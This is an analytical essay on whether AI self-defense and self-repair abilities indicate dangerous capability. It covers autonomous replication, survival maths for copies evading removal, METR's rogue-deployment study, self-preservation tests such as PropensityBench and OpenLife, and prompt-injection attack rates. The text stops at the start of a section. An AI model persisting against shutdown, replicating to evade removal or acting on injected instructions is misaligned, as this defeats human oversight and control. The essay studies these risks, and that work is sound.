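# Is Autonomous Self-Defense and Self-Repair a Meaningful Indicator of Dangerous AI Capability?

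## What self-defense and self-repair mean for an AI system

An AI system depends on software, accounts and machines, which can break down and which other people can attack or switch off. Some researchers argue that a system unable to protect and repair these things could not last long outside human control, and so poses little threat on its own. The question is whether they are right, and how much weight to give a test showing that a model has or lacks these abilities.

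### What there is to maintain

A present-day AI system is built around a model, which is a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A program called the agent software passes the model its instructions, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and keeps it working over many steps. The agent software needs accounts and credentials (passwords, access keys, a means of payment), an operating system and a network connection. The whole system runs on physical computers, which need electricity.

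| Layer | An ordinary fault | A hostile act | Who deals with it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A disk error corrupts the file | Someone steals, alters or deletes the file | The developer's engineers and security staff, or whoever hosts a downloaded copy |
| Agent software | An update to a library breaks one of the agent's tools | Someone plants text that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions (prompt injection) | Programmers, more and more with AI help |
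| Accounts and credentials | An access key expires | Someone steals the key, or a provider closes the account | The account holder and the provider's support staff |
| Operating system and network | Log files fill the disk | An intruder uses a security flaw that nobody has patched | System administrators |
| Hardware and power | A power supply burns out | Someone seizes or unplugs the machine | Technicians, electricians and the power company |

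"Hostile" here means only hostile to the system's continued running. A runaway agent faces the same problem whether a thief steals its server or a police officer seizes the server because the agent is on it.

Many agents do not hold their own weights. They send each request over the internet to the company that runs the model, so that company alone is responsible for the top row of the table.

AI agents already do part of the work in the agent-software row. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts a coding agent five times a day to work on eight of Holloran's software projects. The agent repairs failed builds and updates outside libraries, then submits its changes to Holloran, who reviews and merges them. This is one developer's account, but this division of labor is a useful picture of how unattended agents work at the end of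 2026.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that look after a live web service, uses the shares of incidents by cause that an earlier study reported for a large cloud service. Bugs in the code caused 27.0% of incidents, dependencies 16.4%, infrastructure 15.8%, deployment 13.2%, configuration 12.5%, the database or network 10.5% and authentication 4.6%. Code, configuration and deployment together make up a little over half. A company's own staff introduce these faults while changing the service, so a system that nobody changes would probably have fewer of them, and a larger share of its incidents would come from outside.

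### The terms

Self-repair is an AI system's ability to find and fix faults in whatever keeps it running. Self-defense is its ability to protect its software, weights, credentials and computers from attack or removal. Self-maintenance means both abilities together.

The distinction between self-defense and self-repair is older than language models. Kephart and Chess (2003) wrote *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* for IBM when the company feared that computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to run. They proposed systems with "self-healing", which would detect, diagnose and repair software and hardware failures, and "self-protection", which would defend against malicious attacks and spreading failures. They expected such functions to merge over time into a general "self-maintenance". An administrator would still set the goals, and a self-healing system that found no known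 patch for its problem would alert a human programmer. Two decades later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in a paper that reuses the title *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, gave this work to language-model agents in a demonstration web shop. The agents detected faults well and carried out specific instructions, but were weaker at finding and fixing root causes. According to the paper, people still did most of this upkeep by hand at that time.

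(In interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, "self-repair" is something else: McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one layer of a network and saw another layer compensate, an effect that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found to be real but imperfect.)

Self-maintenance is meant to secure persistence, which means that a system keeps running on a set of computers over time despite faults and attempts to remove it. Replication means that a system copies itself to new computers and runs there. Evaluators often measure replication as part of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) defines as an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges.

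Replication can partly substitute for repair. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out what an AI system would need to sustain itself without people. Its agent treats each machine as disposable and pays for the next one. Such an agent never has to replace a burnt-out power supply, but it does need money, software that works on the new machine, and a copy of itself that survived the old machine's failure. The paper therefore lists the ability to obtain and spend resources as a property separate from persistence.

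An independent threat is harm from an AI system that operates outside anyone's control. The term excludes harm people do with an AI system and harm a system does using only the access its developer gave it. It is broader than "loss of control" in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which uses that phrase only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escaped, sent out thousands of fraudulent emails and lost its server three days later would still pose a small independent threat.

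### Fixing other people's software, maintaining oneself, and wanting to survive

Three claims about a model are easy to conflate but need separate evidence: that it patches software very well, that it could look after itself, and that it would resist removal.

When a model patches someone else's program, a person has usually chosen the program, supplied the code and said what counts as a fix. If the patch is bad, the program fails and the model is unharmed. A system that maintains itself has to notice the problem itself. It may also be working on the software it runs on, so a bad repair can leave it unable to make any more. Even tests that look like self-maintenance tend to leave out this risk. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair real open-source applications while simulated users kept them busy, a long job averaging 68 steps. The agent's own model and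 credentials were not at stake.

Wanting to survive is a matter of propensity, meaning a model's tendency to use an ability rather than the ability itself. Testers infer propensity from behavior alone, so the term assumes nothing about feelings. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model "can do" from what it "would do" and tests the second. The researchers gave each model a task and two tools. The safe tool kept returning errors. The other tool would finish the job, but its description warned of serious harm. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and counted how often the model chose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0% of cases under pressure. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in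 place.

One of the four areas tested was self-proliferation, in which a model copies, modifies or deploys itself without human oversight. The tools were simulated, so a model could score high without being able to copy itself anywhere. The scores, whether high or low, are therefore not evidence of whether a model can self-proliferate.

It is also common for a system to be able to repair itself without being inclined to protect itself. Plenty of ordinary server software restarts a crashed program within seconds, but no one thinks the software wants to avoid being switched off.

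### Evaluations, conditions and indicators

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Testers typically give the model tools and a task in a closed environment, let it try several times, and count the successes. They try to draw out its best performance to learn the most it can do.

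*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a closely related subject, self-replication. It has separate tasks for each of four component abilities: obtaining the weights, setting up on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence. According to AISI, a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but even one that can might fail to put them together in the real world.

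The first half of that reasoning is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. The argument works only if the model really lacks that ability, and a failed test doesn't prove this. The model may have had poor tools or too little time, or it may have held back. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

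How much we would learn from an AI system's inability to defend or repair itself depends on how that ability relates to the harm. We can illustrate the possible relations with a locked front door, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003). Suppose that nobody can get into the house without force unless they have the key. Having the key is then a *necessary condition* of getting in without force, but it doesn't guarantee entry, since someone may have bolted the door from inside. Turning the key in a working lock and pushing open an unbolted door is a *sufficient condition*, because anyone who does that gets in. If a neighbor then sees a light in the hall, the light is an *indicator* that someone has got in. It makes this more likely, but a timer could have switched it on, and someone could be inside with the light off. In the encyclopedia's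 terms, the light would be a reason for thinking that someone is inside, not a reason why they are.

With numbers the difference is plain. Say a light shows in nine out of ten houses that someone has entered and in one out of ten that nobody has. Seeing a light multiplies the odds of entry by nine, and seeing darkness divides them by nine, which still leaves some chance. Learning that nobody has a key takes the chance of unforced entry to zero. More generally, write M for "the system can maintain itself" and T for "the system is an independent threat". M is an indicator of T if

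P(M | T) > P(M | not T),

that is, if systems that pose the threat have the ability more often than systems that do not. M is a necessary condition if every system that poses the threat has it. Then P(M | T) = 1, and it follows that P(T | not M) = 0.

Self-maintenance may be a requirement for an AI system to pose an independent threat, or only a sign that it could. If it is a requirement, a well-established inability to maintain itself rules out that threat. If it is only a sign, the same finding is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if it is a requirement for independent threats, a system that could not last a day on its own might still do harm through access its developer gave it.

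Self-maintenance would not be sufficient either, on any common view. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system escapes control only if it has the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

### A month unattended

In a harmless case, someone sets up an agent to run a small website that shows tide times, rents a server for it, and goes away for a month. The agent runs on that server and reaches its model through a company's paid service. Several things could stop the site.

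- The program crashes, or its log files fill the disk. The agent can restart it, clear the disk and correct the code, all of which is software work.
- The supplier of the tide data changes its format. This is software work too, provided the agent notices that the site is showing nonsense.
- The certificate that lets browsers connect securely expires. A short script can renew it.
- An intruder gets in through a known vulnerability. Patching in time is software work, and so is rebuilding the site afterwards if there is a clean backup.
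- A visitor sends a message with a prompt injection in it. Software can limit what such a message sets off, but Bengio and colleagues describe these attacks as particularly difficult to defend against.
- The hosting company wants a code that it has sent to the owner's phone. Only the owner can supply it.
- The payment card expires, or the account with the model company reaches its spending limit. This takes money or the owner's authority, and it also stops the model that would have diagnosed the problem.
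- The server's power supply fails. A technician has to replace it. An agent with a backup, a working account and some money could move the site to another machine, but only if a copy of the agent was running somewhere else.

Most of the list is software work, which agents do fairly well when faults come one at a time. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 repair problems on live systems, and Tian and colleagues cite a best result of 78.5% of faults mitigated on it. In Tian and colleagues' own test, where faults arrived continuously, the best score was 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair in time. That test was much harsher than a month alone running the tide site would be, since the site can be down for an afternoon. In the test, about six faults were active at once, each lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the agent had under two minutes per turn.

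The larger difficulty is that an agent will face more than one fault in a month. If it fixes each serious fault with probability *p*, and any failure is final, it survives *n* faults with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 78.5% repair rate, its chance of surviving five faults is about 30%. To have a 90% chance, it would need a repair rate of roughly 98%. These assumptions are too strict, since an agent can often try again and everyday faults are easier than benchmark problems. But the calculation shows why an agent with a respectable repair rate can still be unlikely to last the month.

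The nearest thing to a real trial is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each organized around its own continued existence. The researchers removed a default instruction against self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-started activity rose steeply afterwards, though other changes in the same period may have contributed. No agent earned enough to keep running once a starting balance of $600 ran out, and the researchers then provided an allowance of $15 a day. The first income was $5, from a stranger who bought one agent's book of essays on day 85.

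People also created the accounts and repaired failures throughout. The agents could not get past sign-up pages that required phone verification, and logins failed. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The researchers concluded that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is markedly worse at finding and solving problems that affect its own persistence. This was not a controlled experiment, and the agents spent much of their time on music and essays, so the result is a poor guide to what a system built only to stay online could do.

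In both cases, companies help the agent keep running. The tide site's hosting company replaces the power supply, and the card issuer sends a new card. If an agent were running outside anyone's control, those companies would have good reason to cut it off.

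## The argument that an AI unable to protect itself is no independent threat

An AI system operating outside anyone's control would have to keep running while people tried to stop it. Hjalmar Wijk studies how AI could come to cause harm at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In June 2024 he wrote that if an AI clearly could not manage the security work needed to avoid an easy shutdown, that would be "a fairly strong argument" that it could not pose a threat.

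People at METR had been thinking about similar questions for some time. In a 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes described a test of whether anyone could get a model, with further training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". An earlier post by Wijk, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, was a self-described rough attempt to say how capable a model would have to be before these abilities posed a significant risk. The 2024 comment focuses on one of these abilities, resistance to removal, and argues that an AI without it is no independent threat.

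### The exchange and the correction

The comment came in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the post that started the discussion, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that the world was nearing a point of no return. Segerie thought that once a model could earn enough money to support itself and adapt to avoid detection, it would probably be too late to remove it.

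Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed, arguing that rogue agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power, and they would have to fool the police if they spent a lot of money. Ngo wrote that a superintelligence could do all this, but that models of roughly human ability would do more damage by subverting important institutions.

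Wijk, who made the inability argument, took the danger seriously and was less optimistic than Ngo about removing the agents. Wijk thought that in a world like that of 2024, roughly human-level rogue AIs might be difficult to shut down completely even with a concerted global effort, just as insurgent groups and hacker networks have been hard to eliminate. None of the skills involved seemed superhuman to Wijk, but many were challenging, so a model might well lack them, and a test could show whether it did.

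Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the argument held for an AI that had already gone rogue. But he objected that a developer might give an AI extensive access inside the company with few controls, and that the AI could cause serious problems through that access without having to survive on its own. Wijk agreed that the claim had been too broad and edited the comment to cover only rogue agents operating independently, explicitly excluding sabotage from within a lab.

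Wijk also said that an AI with these skills would not necessarily be able to take over, or even cause significant damage, and would probably not get as much computing power as a well-resourced company. In this argument, the ability to resist removal is a necessary condition for being an independent threat, but not a sufficient one.

### The argument in steps

The corrected argument can be rebuilt like this:

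1. Causing serious harm independently takes time.
2. To last that long against opposition, an AI system needs both self-defense and self-repair.
3. This AI system lacks at least one of them.
4. So this AI system is not a serious independent threat.

The original comment mentioned only security work. The rebuilt version adds self-repair because an agent that keeps every intruder out still stops working when its disk fills up. It includes the word "serious" because even a few days of fraudulent email counts as a small independent threat under the definition in section 1, and nobody in the discussion was trying to rule out threats that small.

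*Safety Cases*, a 2024 framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, lists four kinds of argument. One of them, inability, is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. The argument here is narrower, since it covers a single route to harm.

The steps are logically valid: if the three premises are true, the conclusion is too. But nobody is certain of the premises, and the doubts add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each can be sure of the conclusion only to 70% or more on the strength of this argument. (This doesn't mean a 30% chance of a threat. An AI system can be harmless for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument.)

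### How much time harm takes

If an AI needs time to cause harm, whether that protects us depends on how long the harm takes and how soon the system is likely to stop running. Suppose the system has the same chance *h* of stopping permanently each day, whether from a fault or because someone removes it. It then lasts *d* days with probability (1 − *h*)ᵈ.

| Daily chance of going down for good | Still running after 3 days | After 30 days | After a year |
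|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 21% | about 1 in 135 million |
| 1% | 97% | 74% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 69% |

A system with a 5% chance of going down each day lasts 20 days on average. That is far too short for a plan that takes a year, such as building up enough money and computing power to compete with an AI company, but usually long enough for one that takes a few days. Some harms also outlast the system that caused them. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, the damage remains even if its server shuts down an hour later.

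How many days a plan takes also depends on how fast the agent works. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. A harm that consists mostly of such work could take much less time than human experience suggests, but waiting for a payment to clear or winning a stranger's trust still takes about as long.

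The premise is plausible for the harms that most worried people in the 2024 discussion, in which rogue systems grow and improve over months or years, but it fails for quick harms. Anyone who argues that an AI is no independent threat because it cannot maintain itself should therefore state how long the harm would take.

### Opposition, and copying instead of repairing

The claim that an AI must be able to defend and repair itself to survive assumes that somebody is trying to remove it. One participant in the discussion was only about 60% confident that humanity would hunt down and shut down all autonomous AIs. The participant knew of no laws against such systems, an effective response would need many countries to cooperate, and the public might not mind agents that behaved like small businesses. An agent that nobody is looking for needs much less self-defense, although it still has to deal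 with ordinary faults and criminals.

Ngo answered that the opposition would depend on scale. The authorities would have many ways to notice an operation that spent millions of dollars on computing, and the agents would become more visible as they did more work. This partly supports the premise that an AI would face opposition, since serious harm tends to create it. The support is weaker if an agent can stay quiet for a long time and do its damage at the end. Another participant worried about such an AI lying dormant on many machines while nobody has much incentive to look for it.

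The more basic difficulty is that a system can survive by copying itself. Take a system with a 5% daily chance of going down for good and no ability to repair anything. Alone, it has a 21% chance of lasting 30 days. Now let each copy also make 0.1 new copies a day on average, or one every ten days. Each day the expected number of copies is multiplied by 1 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.05, so after 30 days it is

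1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3.

The copies are no sturdier, but we should expect more of them at the end of the month than at the start. Under these assumptions, copying can substitute for repair, so the premise as written is false.

The average is a little misleading, though, because a few lucky runs end with many copies while many runs end with none. If each copy has a 10% chance a day of making one new copy, independently of everything else, the chance that no copies are left by day 30 is 42%. Copying therefore raises the system's chance of lasting the month from 21% to 58%. A single system would need to cut its daily risk from 5% to about 1.8% to do as well. Most of the danger comes early, when losing one or two copies can leave none.

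These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rates. The calculation also leaves out several factors, most of which work against the copies.

Defenders learn, so the risk to each copy can rise over time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that patching the vulnerabilities a traditional computer worm uses can halt its spread. If defenders take ten days to work out how to find the copies, and the daily risk then rises from 5% to 15%, the expected number of copies on day 30 falls from 4.3 to about 0.6. To avoid this, the copies would have to change in response to the defenders. This is the "adaptation" in "autonomous replication and adaptation", and it is close to self-defense.

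Large numbers of copies attract attention, as Ngo said. Suppose each additional copy raises every copy's daily risk by one percentage point. With six copies the risk is 10% a day, which equals the rate of copying, so growth stalls at around six. A population that can't defend itself might then persist for a while, but it would stay small.

The copies may also share a weakness, because they run the same software and may use the same payment account or credentials. The calculation leaves this out by treating each loss as independent. If defenders had a 2% chance each day of finding something that removes every copy at once, the chance that any copy lasts 30 days would drop from 58% to about 32%. Faster copying would help a little, but could never raise it above 55%, the chance that 30 days pass without such a discovery.

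This last omission matters most for the argument, because copying protects a system only against accidents that affect its copies separately. If all the copies share a weakness, the system has to find and fix it, or at least vary the copies so that they no longer share it. Agents that reach their model through a company's service are an extreme case, because the company can stop all of them by closing the accounts they use, however many machines the agent software is on.

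The calculation also holds only if the system can replicate, but a system that is poor at repairing its software may well be poor at installing it on a new machine.

A weaker premise is easier to defend, namely that to last against opposition, a system must either defend and repair itself or copy itself faster than it loses copies and avoid failures that remove them all. Under this premise, showing that a system is no independent threat takes more than showing that it cannot look after one set of computers. It must also be unable to replicate fast enough, or there must be good reason to expect a failure that removes every copy before the system does serious harm.

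### Showing that a model lacks the ability

Wijk's argument starts with a demanding condition, "if it's clear". In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) said that evaluations at the AI company Anthropic aim to make the case that a model will not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions, and called this "a really hard claim to support".

In 2026 METR reached a conclusion close to the one this argument depends on. It studied the most capable agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March, and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation or keep it running if the company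 made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were notably weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling their adversaries than at software work that is easy to check.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which introduces a podcast episode on the study, names Wijk and Ajeya Cotra as the researchers who led it. Much like the 2024 comment, the study bases its reassurance on what the AI could not survive, and treats the AI's ability to get started as a separate matter.

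The finding is that the agents would have lost to an active investigation and to a high-priority effort, so it doesn't cover a small deployment that nobody was looking for. It also concerns agents inside AI companies, where the defender owns the machines and can inspect or switch off all of them. Outside, defenders would first have to find the agent, which would make its survival easier, but the agent would have to get its own computers, which would make survival harder. We can't tell from this finding which effect is larger.

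The finding is also from early 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", and those months have now passed. The result is therefore not evidence that a model released in the autumn of 2026 lacks the ability.

Such findings also go out of date because whether an agent's self-defense is good enough depends on who is trying to remove it. "Not easily shut down" could mean outlasting a hosting company's routine checks or outlasting several governments for a year. Defenders use AI as well, so a model that could have held out against one year's defenders might not hold out against the next year's. If the weights are public, other people can also train the model further after the test. Barnes's version of the question allowed for this by asking what anyone could induce a model to do, including through more training.

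A developer could still support the premise well for a particular model over a limited period. It would have to specify the opponents, give the model good tools and plenty of attempts, and find that the model fails by a wide margin. The margin must be wide to allow for better agent software and some error in the test.

### A bound or a proxy

The rest of the 2024 exchange was about the broader set of ARA abilities and what a developer should conclude when a model has or lacks them. Greenblatt thought that ruling out ARA was a fairly natural way to *mostly* rule out relatively direct danger, which made it a reasonable threshold for roughly bounding danger. Ngo called ARA a proxy that correlates with other threats and is easier to measure. He said people had introduced it as a benchmark and then started to treat it as a threat in itself.

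Ngo and Greenblatt disagreed less than this suggests. Ngo accepted that a model without ARA abilities poses little danger, but thought this was because ARA requires little skill. He argued that most people could do tasks such as buying computing power, whereas the more plausible threats involve hacking at an expert or superhuman level. Greenblatt replied that ARA would take a decent software engineer, though not necessarily an amazing one. Ngo conceded that this was probably right but stood by his overall point.

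Lacking ARA abilities can rule out a model being dangerous even if having them is only weak evidence that it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 40 have ARA abilities, and the only five dangerous models are among those 40. A model without the abilities is then certainly not dangerous, while a model with them has only a 12.5% chance of being dangerous. Greenblatt was interested mainly in the first fact and Ngo in the second.

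The example assumes that any model capable enough to be dangerous can also clear the low bar. This is a fair assumption about people, since an expert hacker can rent a server, but AI abilities are more uneven. The *OpenLife* agents, for instance, could write essays but could not get past phone verification. A model might find vulnerabilities as well as an expert does and still fail an ARA test at a step like phone verification. If one of the five dangerous models did so, a model that failed the test would have a 1 in 61 chance of being dangerous. Greenblatt's "mostly" allows for some such cases. The bound is weakest where a person could easily complete the missing step for the agent, for example by lending it a phone number.

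They differed more over what happens after a model acquires the abilities. Greenblatt thought that an ARA-capable model would need to be only moderately good at improving itself or training successors for the situation to look fairly frightening. It would also be hard to rule out this ability by testing, because there are so many routes to self-improvement. Ngo replied that a rogue agent would have so much less computing power than the AI companies that it would fall behind unless it was exceptionally good at replication or self-improvement, or the companies slowed down a great deal.

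Greenblatt's main concern was that if the companies paused because their models seemed dangerous, rogue agents might carry on and overtake them. Ngo expected that a world able to coordinate a pause could also restrict rogue agents. Greenblatt thought that cutting the agents off completely might be considerably harder than the slowdown itself, and estimated that quite powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. How much rogue agents would matter during a pause therefore depends a good deal on how hard they are to remove, which a test of self-defense would be designed to measure.

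## The skeptics' case from insecure software and the lack of a self to maintain

Some skeptics doubt that today's AI systems can protect themselves or have any reason to try. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks AI companies oversell their models' security skills and points to holes in one company's own software. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, says no AI agent can reliably stop outsiders from giving it orders. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, holds that only a system that must maintain itself can care about surviving. None of them was defending the inability argument, and Schneier meant his point as a warning. But if they are right, today's AI systems are bad at self-defense or indifferent to it.

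### Anthropic's leaked code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its agent software for programmers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the company had also recently left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Mythos. Within days of the source code leak, the security company Adversa AI found a critical flaw in Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). About a week after the leak, Anthropic presented Mythos as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

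That April, Newport joked in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, "I guess Anthropic forgot to use Mythos to clean up their own software." The joke was an aside in a longer argument that Mythos was an incremental advance. Newport noted that language models had been finding and exploiting flaws for years, and that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark where its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%. Other people had found some of the same flaws with small, cheap models. Newport concluded that we should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

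The call for independent checks is sound, but the evidence from small models is weaker than it looks. A reader's comment under Newport's essay quotes AISLE, the security company that ran the test, as saying it gave the models the vulnerable code directly, often with hints. A model searching on its own has to find that code in the whole program.

Neither mishap was a test of Mythos, which is a different problem with the joke about the leak. The leak was a publishing mistake, and a model that finds flaws in code can't stop someone from uploading the wrong file unless somebody has it check the upload. CSO Online's *Claude Code is still vulnerable to an attack Anthropic has already fixed* (2026) indicates that Anthropic already had a fix for the flaw but had not yet put it into the product.

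Companies often leave known flaws unfixed. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, on vulnerabilities in general: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." Lindner was also skeptical about Mythos, but his reason undercuts Newport's joke. If finding flaws was never the bottleneck, a flaw in a company's product is little evidence about how well its tools find flaws.

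A serious flaw in a company's software is only weak evidence that its bug-finding model is poor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company with an excellent model has a 60% chance of shipping such a flaw in a given season, because its staff are in a hurry, and a company with a mediocre model has an 80% chance. Someone who was 50% confident that the model was excellent should be 43% confident after hearing about the flaw.

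Testing the model directly would give strong evidence. Testers could plant ten serious flaws in a large program, ask the model to secure it, and count how many it fixed. If the flaws are independent, a model that catches 20% of such flaws would be about 4,000 times more likely to fix exactly two than a model that catches 80%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so it would also help to have experts attack the repaired program and to compare it with a copy that human engineers had secured.

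To test self-defense, testers would have to leave out the request to find bugs. They would put the flaw in the agent's own software, give the agent an unrelated job, and see whether it found and fixed the flaw before an intruder used it. A model could be very good at finding bugs on request and still fail this test, as the *OpenLife* results suggest. The flaw in Claude Code isn't evidence on this point either, because Anthropic's engineers, not Claude Code, were responsible for the program's security.

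### Agents that take orders from strangers

*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, August 2025) discusses a demonstration of prompt injection in which hidden text in a shared document made ChatGPT give away a user's access keys. Schneier writes, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traced the problem to the fact that language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, with no guarantee that they will obey only the instructions. Old telephone networks had a similar weakness because they carried control signals on the same line as voices, and phone companies fixed it by separating the two. Schneier thought nobody could do the same for language models, because their usefulness depends on responding to their input, and he expected defenses to be piecemeal.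 In July 2026, researchers at a leading AI conference argued that the way models identify who is instructing them makes full security impossible, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*.

Prompt injection counts as a failure of self-defense even if the agent never stops running. The agent's instructions are part of its software, and an agent that has lost control of them may run well but serve someone else's purposes.

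The largest published test of this was a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks, and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. Contestants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the researchers call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

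Several other tests appeared in 2026. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report Anthropic's results for two of its models. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark of 40 agent tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new Beam model with ten other models whose weights are public.

| Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
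|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February (VentureBeat) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| The same model, operating a computer screen | One attempt | 17.8% |
| | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| 13 models, March (Dziemian and colleagues) | Human contestants, share of all attempts | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Claude Opus 5, July (The Decoder) | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 3.7%, or 0% with two added defenses |
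| Many models, October (*INFUSE*) | No defenses, average over attacked runs | 19.6% |
| 11 open-weight models, November (Reflection AI) | One fixed attack message | 0% to 45.4%, or 0% to 11.6% with a short written policy |

Much of the variation comes from how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once within 12 attempts. The actual figure was only 78.6% after 200, so in some scenarios almost every attempt must have failed. Even a 0.5% chance per attempt would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. The fixed message worked on Beam less than 4% of the time, but when Reflection AI had an automated attacker make up to 200 varied attempts per scenario, it succeeded in most scenarios.

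Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Read strictly, Schneier's statement still holds after the 2026 results. But attackers do have a harder time than they used to against the best-defended agents. On another benchmark that The Decoder reports, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

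A runaway agent would have to supply its own defenses. The two additions that brought Opus 5 to zero are separate programs, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. The agent would have these only if it brought them along or built its own. It would also have no staff to find and fix new weaknesses. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's testers discovered a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent in late 2025, the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. A runaway agent could easily keep a written policy, though. Reflection AI's policy, a few sentences telling the agent to treat outside text as information and never as instructions, cut one model's failure rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. So the undefended figures are the better guide to how a runaway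 agent would fare, but a competent one could improve on them.

### Whether a redirectable agent is safer

An agent that anyone can redirect is easier to stop, so it may be less dangerous. SecurityWeek mentions tests in which defenders planted deceptive text to lure attacking AI agents into decoys and dead ends, cutting the attacks' success by up to 91%. The method might work on many copies at once, because copies of the same model are likely to fall for the same text. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several families of models, which could be a shared weakness that copying doesn't protect against.

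The defenders would first have to get the agent to read their text. That is easier if the agent supports itself, since it can hardly earn money or rent servers without reading what strangers write. An agent could protect itself by reading less, but it would probably also earn less.

However, attackers can use the same weakness on agents that already have valuable access. A company's agent may be able to read email, change code or make payments, and an attacker who tries thousands of such agents can profit from a single success. Because the winning attacks in the contest usually left no trace in the agent's reply, the owner might not notice for a long time. An agent that a criminal has taken over is not an independent threat, since a person is directing it, but the harm to victims is the same.

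Weakness to prompt injection therefore makes an AI system less of a threat on its own but easier for other people to misuse. Far more agents now work for people than operate outside human control, so the weakness probably adds more danger than it removes. That could change, because whatever makes a company's agent harder to hijack would also make a runaway copy of it harder to stop. As research on preventing prompt injection succeeds, it weakens the argument that AI systems can't defend themselves because defenders could redirect them.

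### Why Di Paolo thinks a chatbot cannot care

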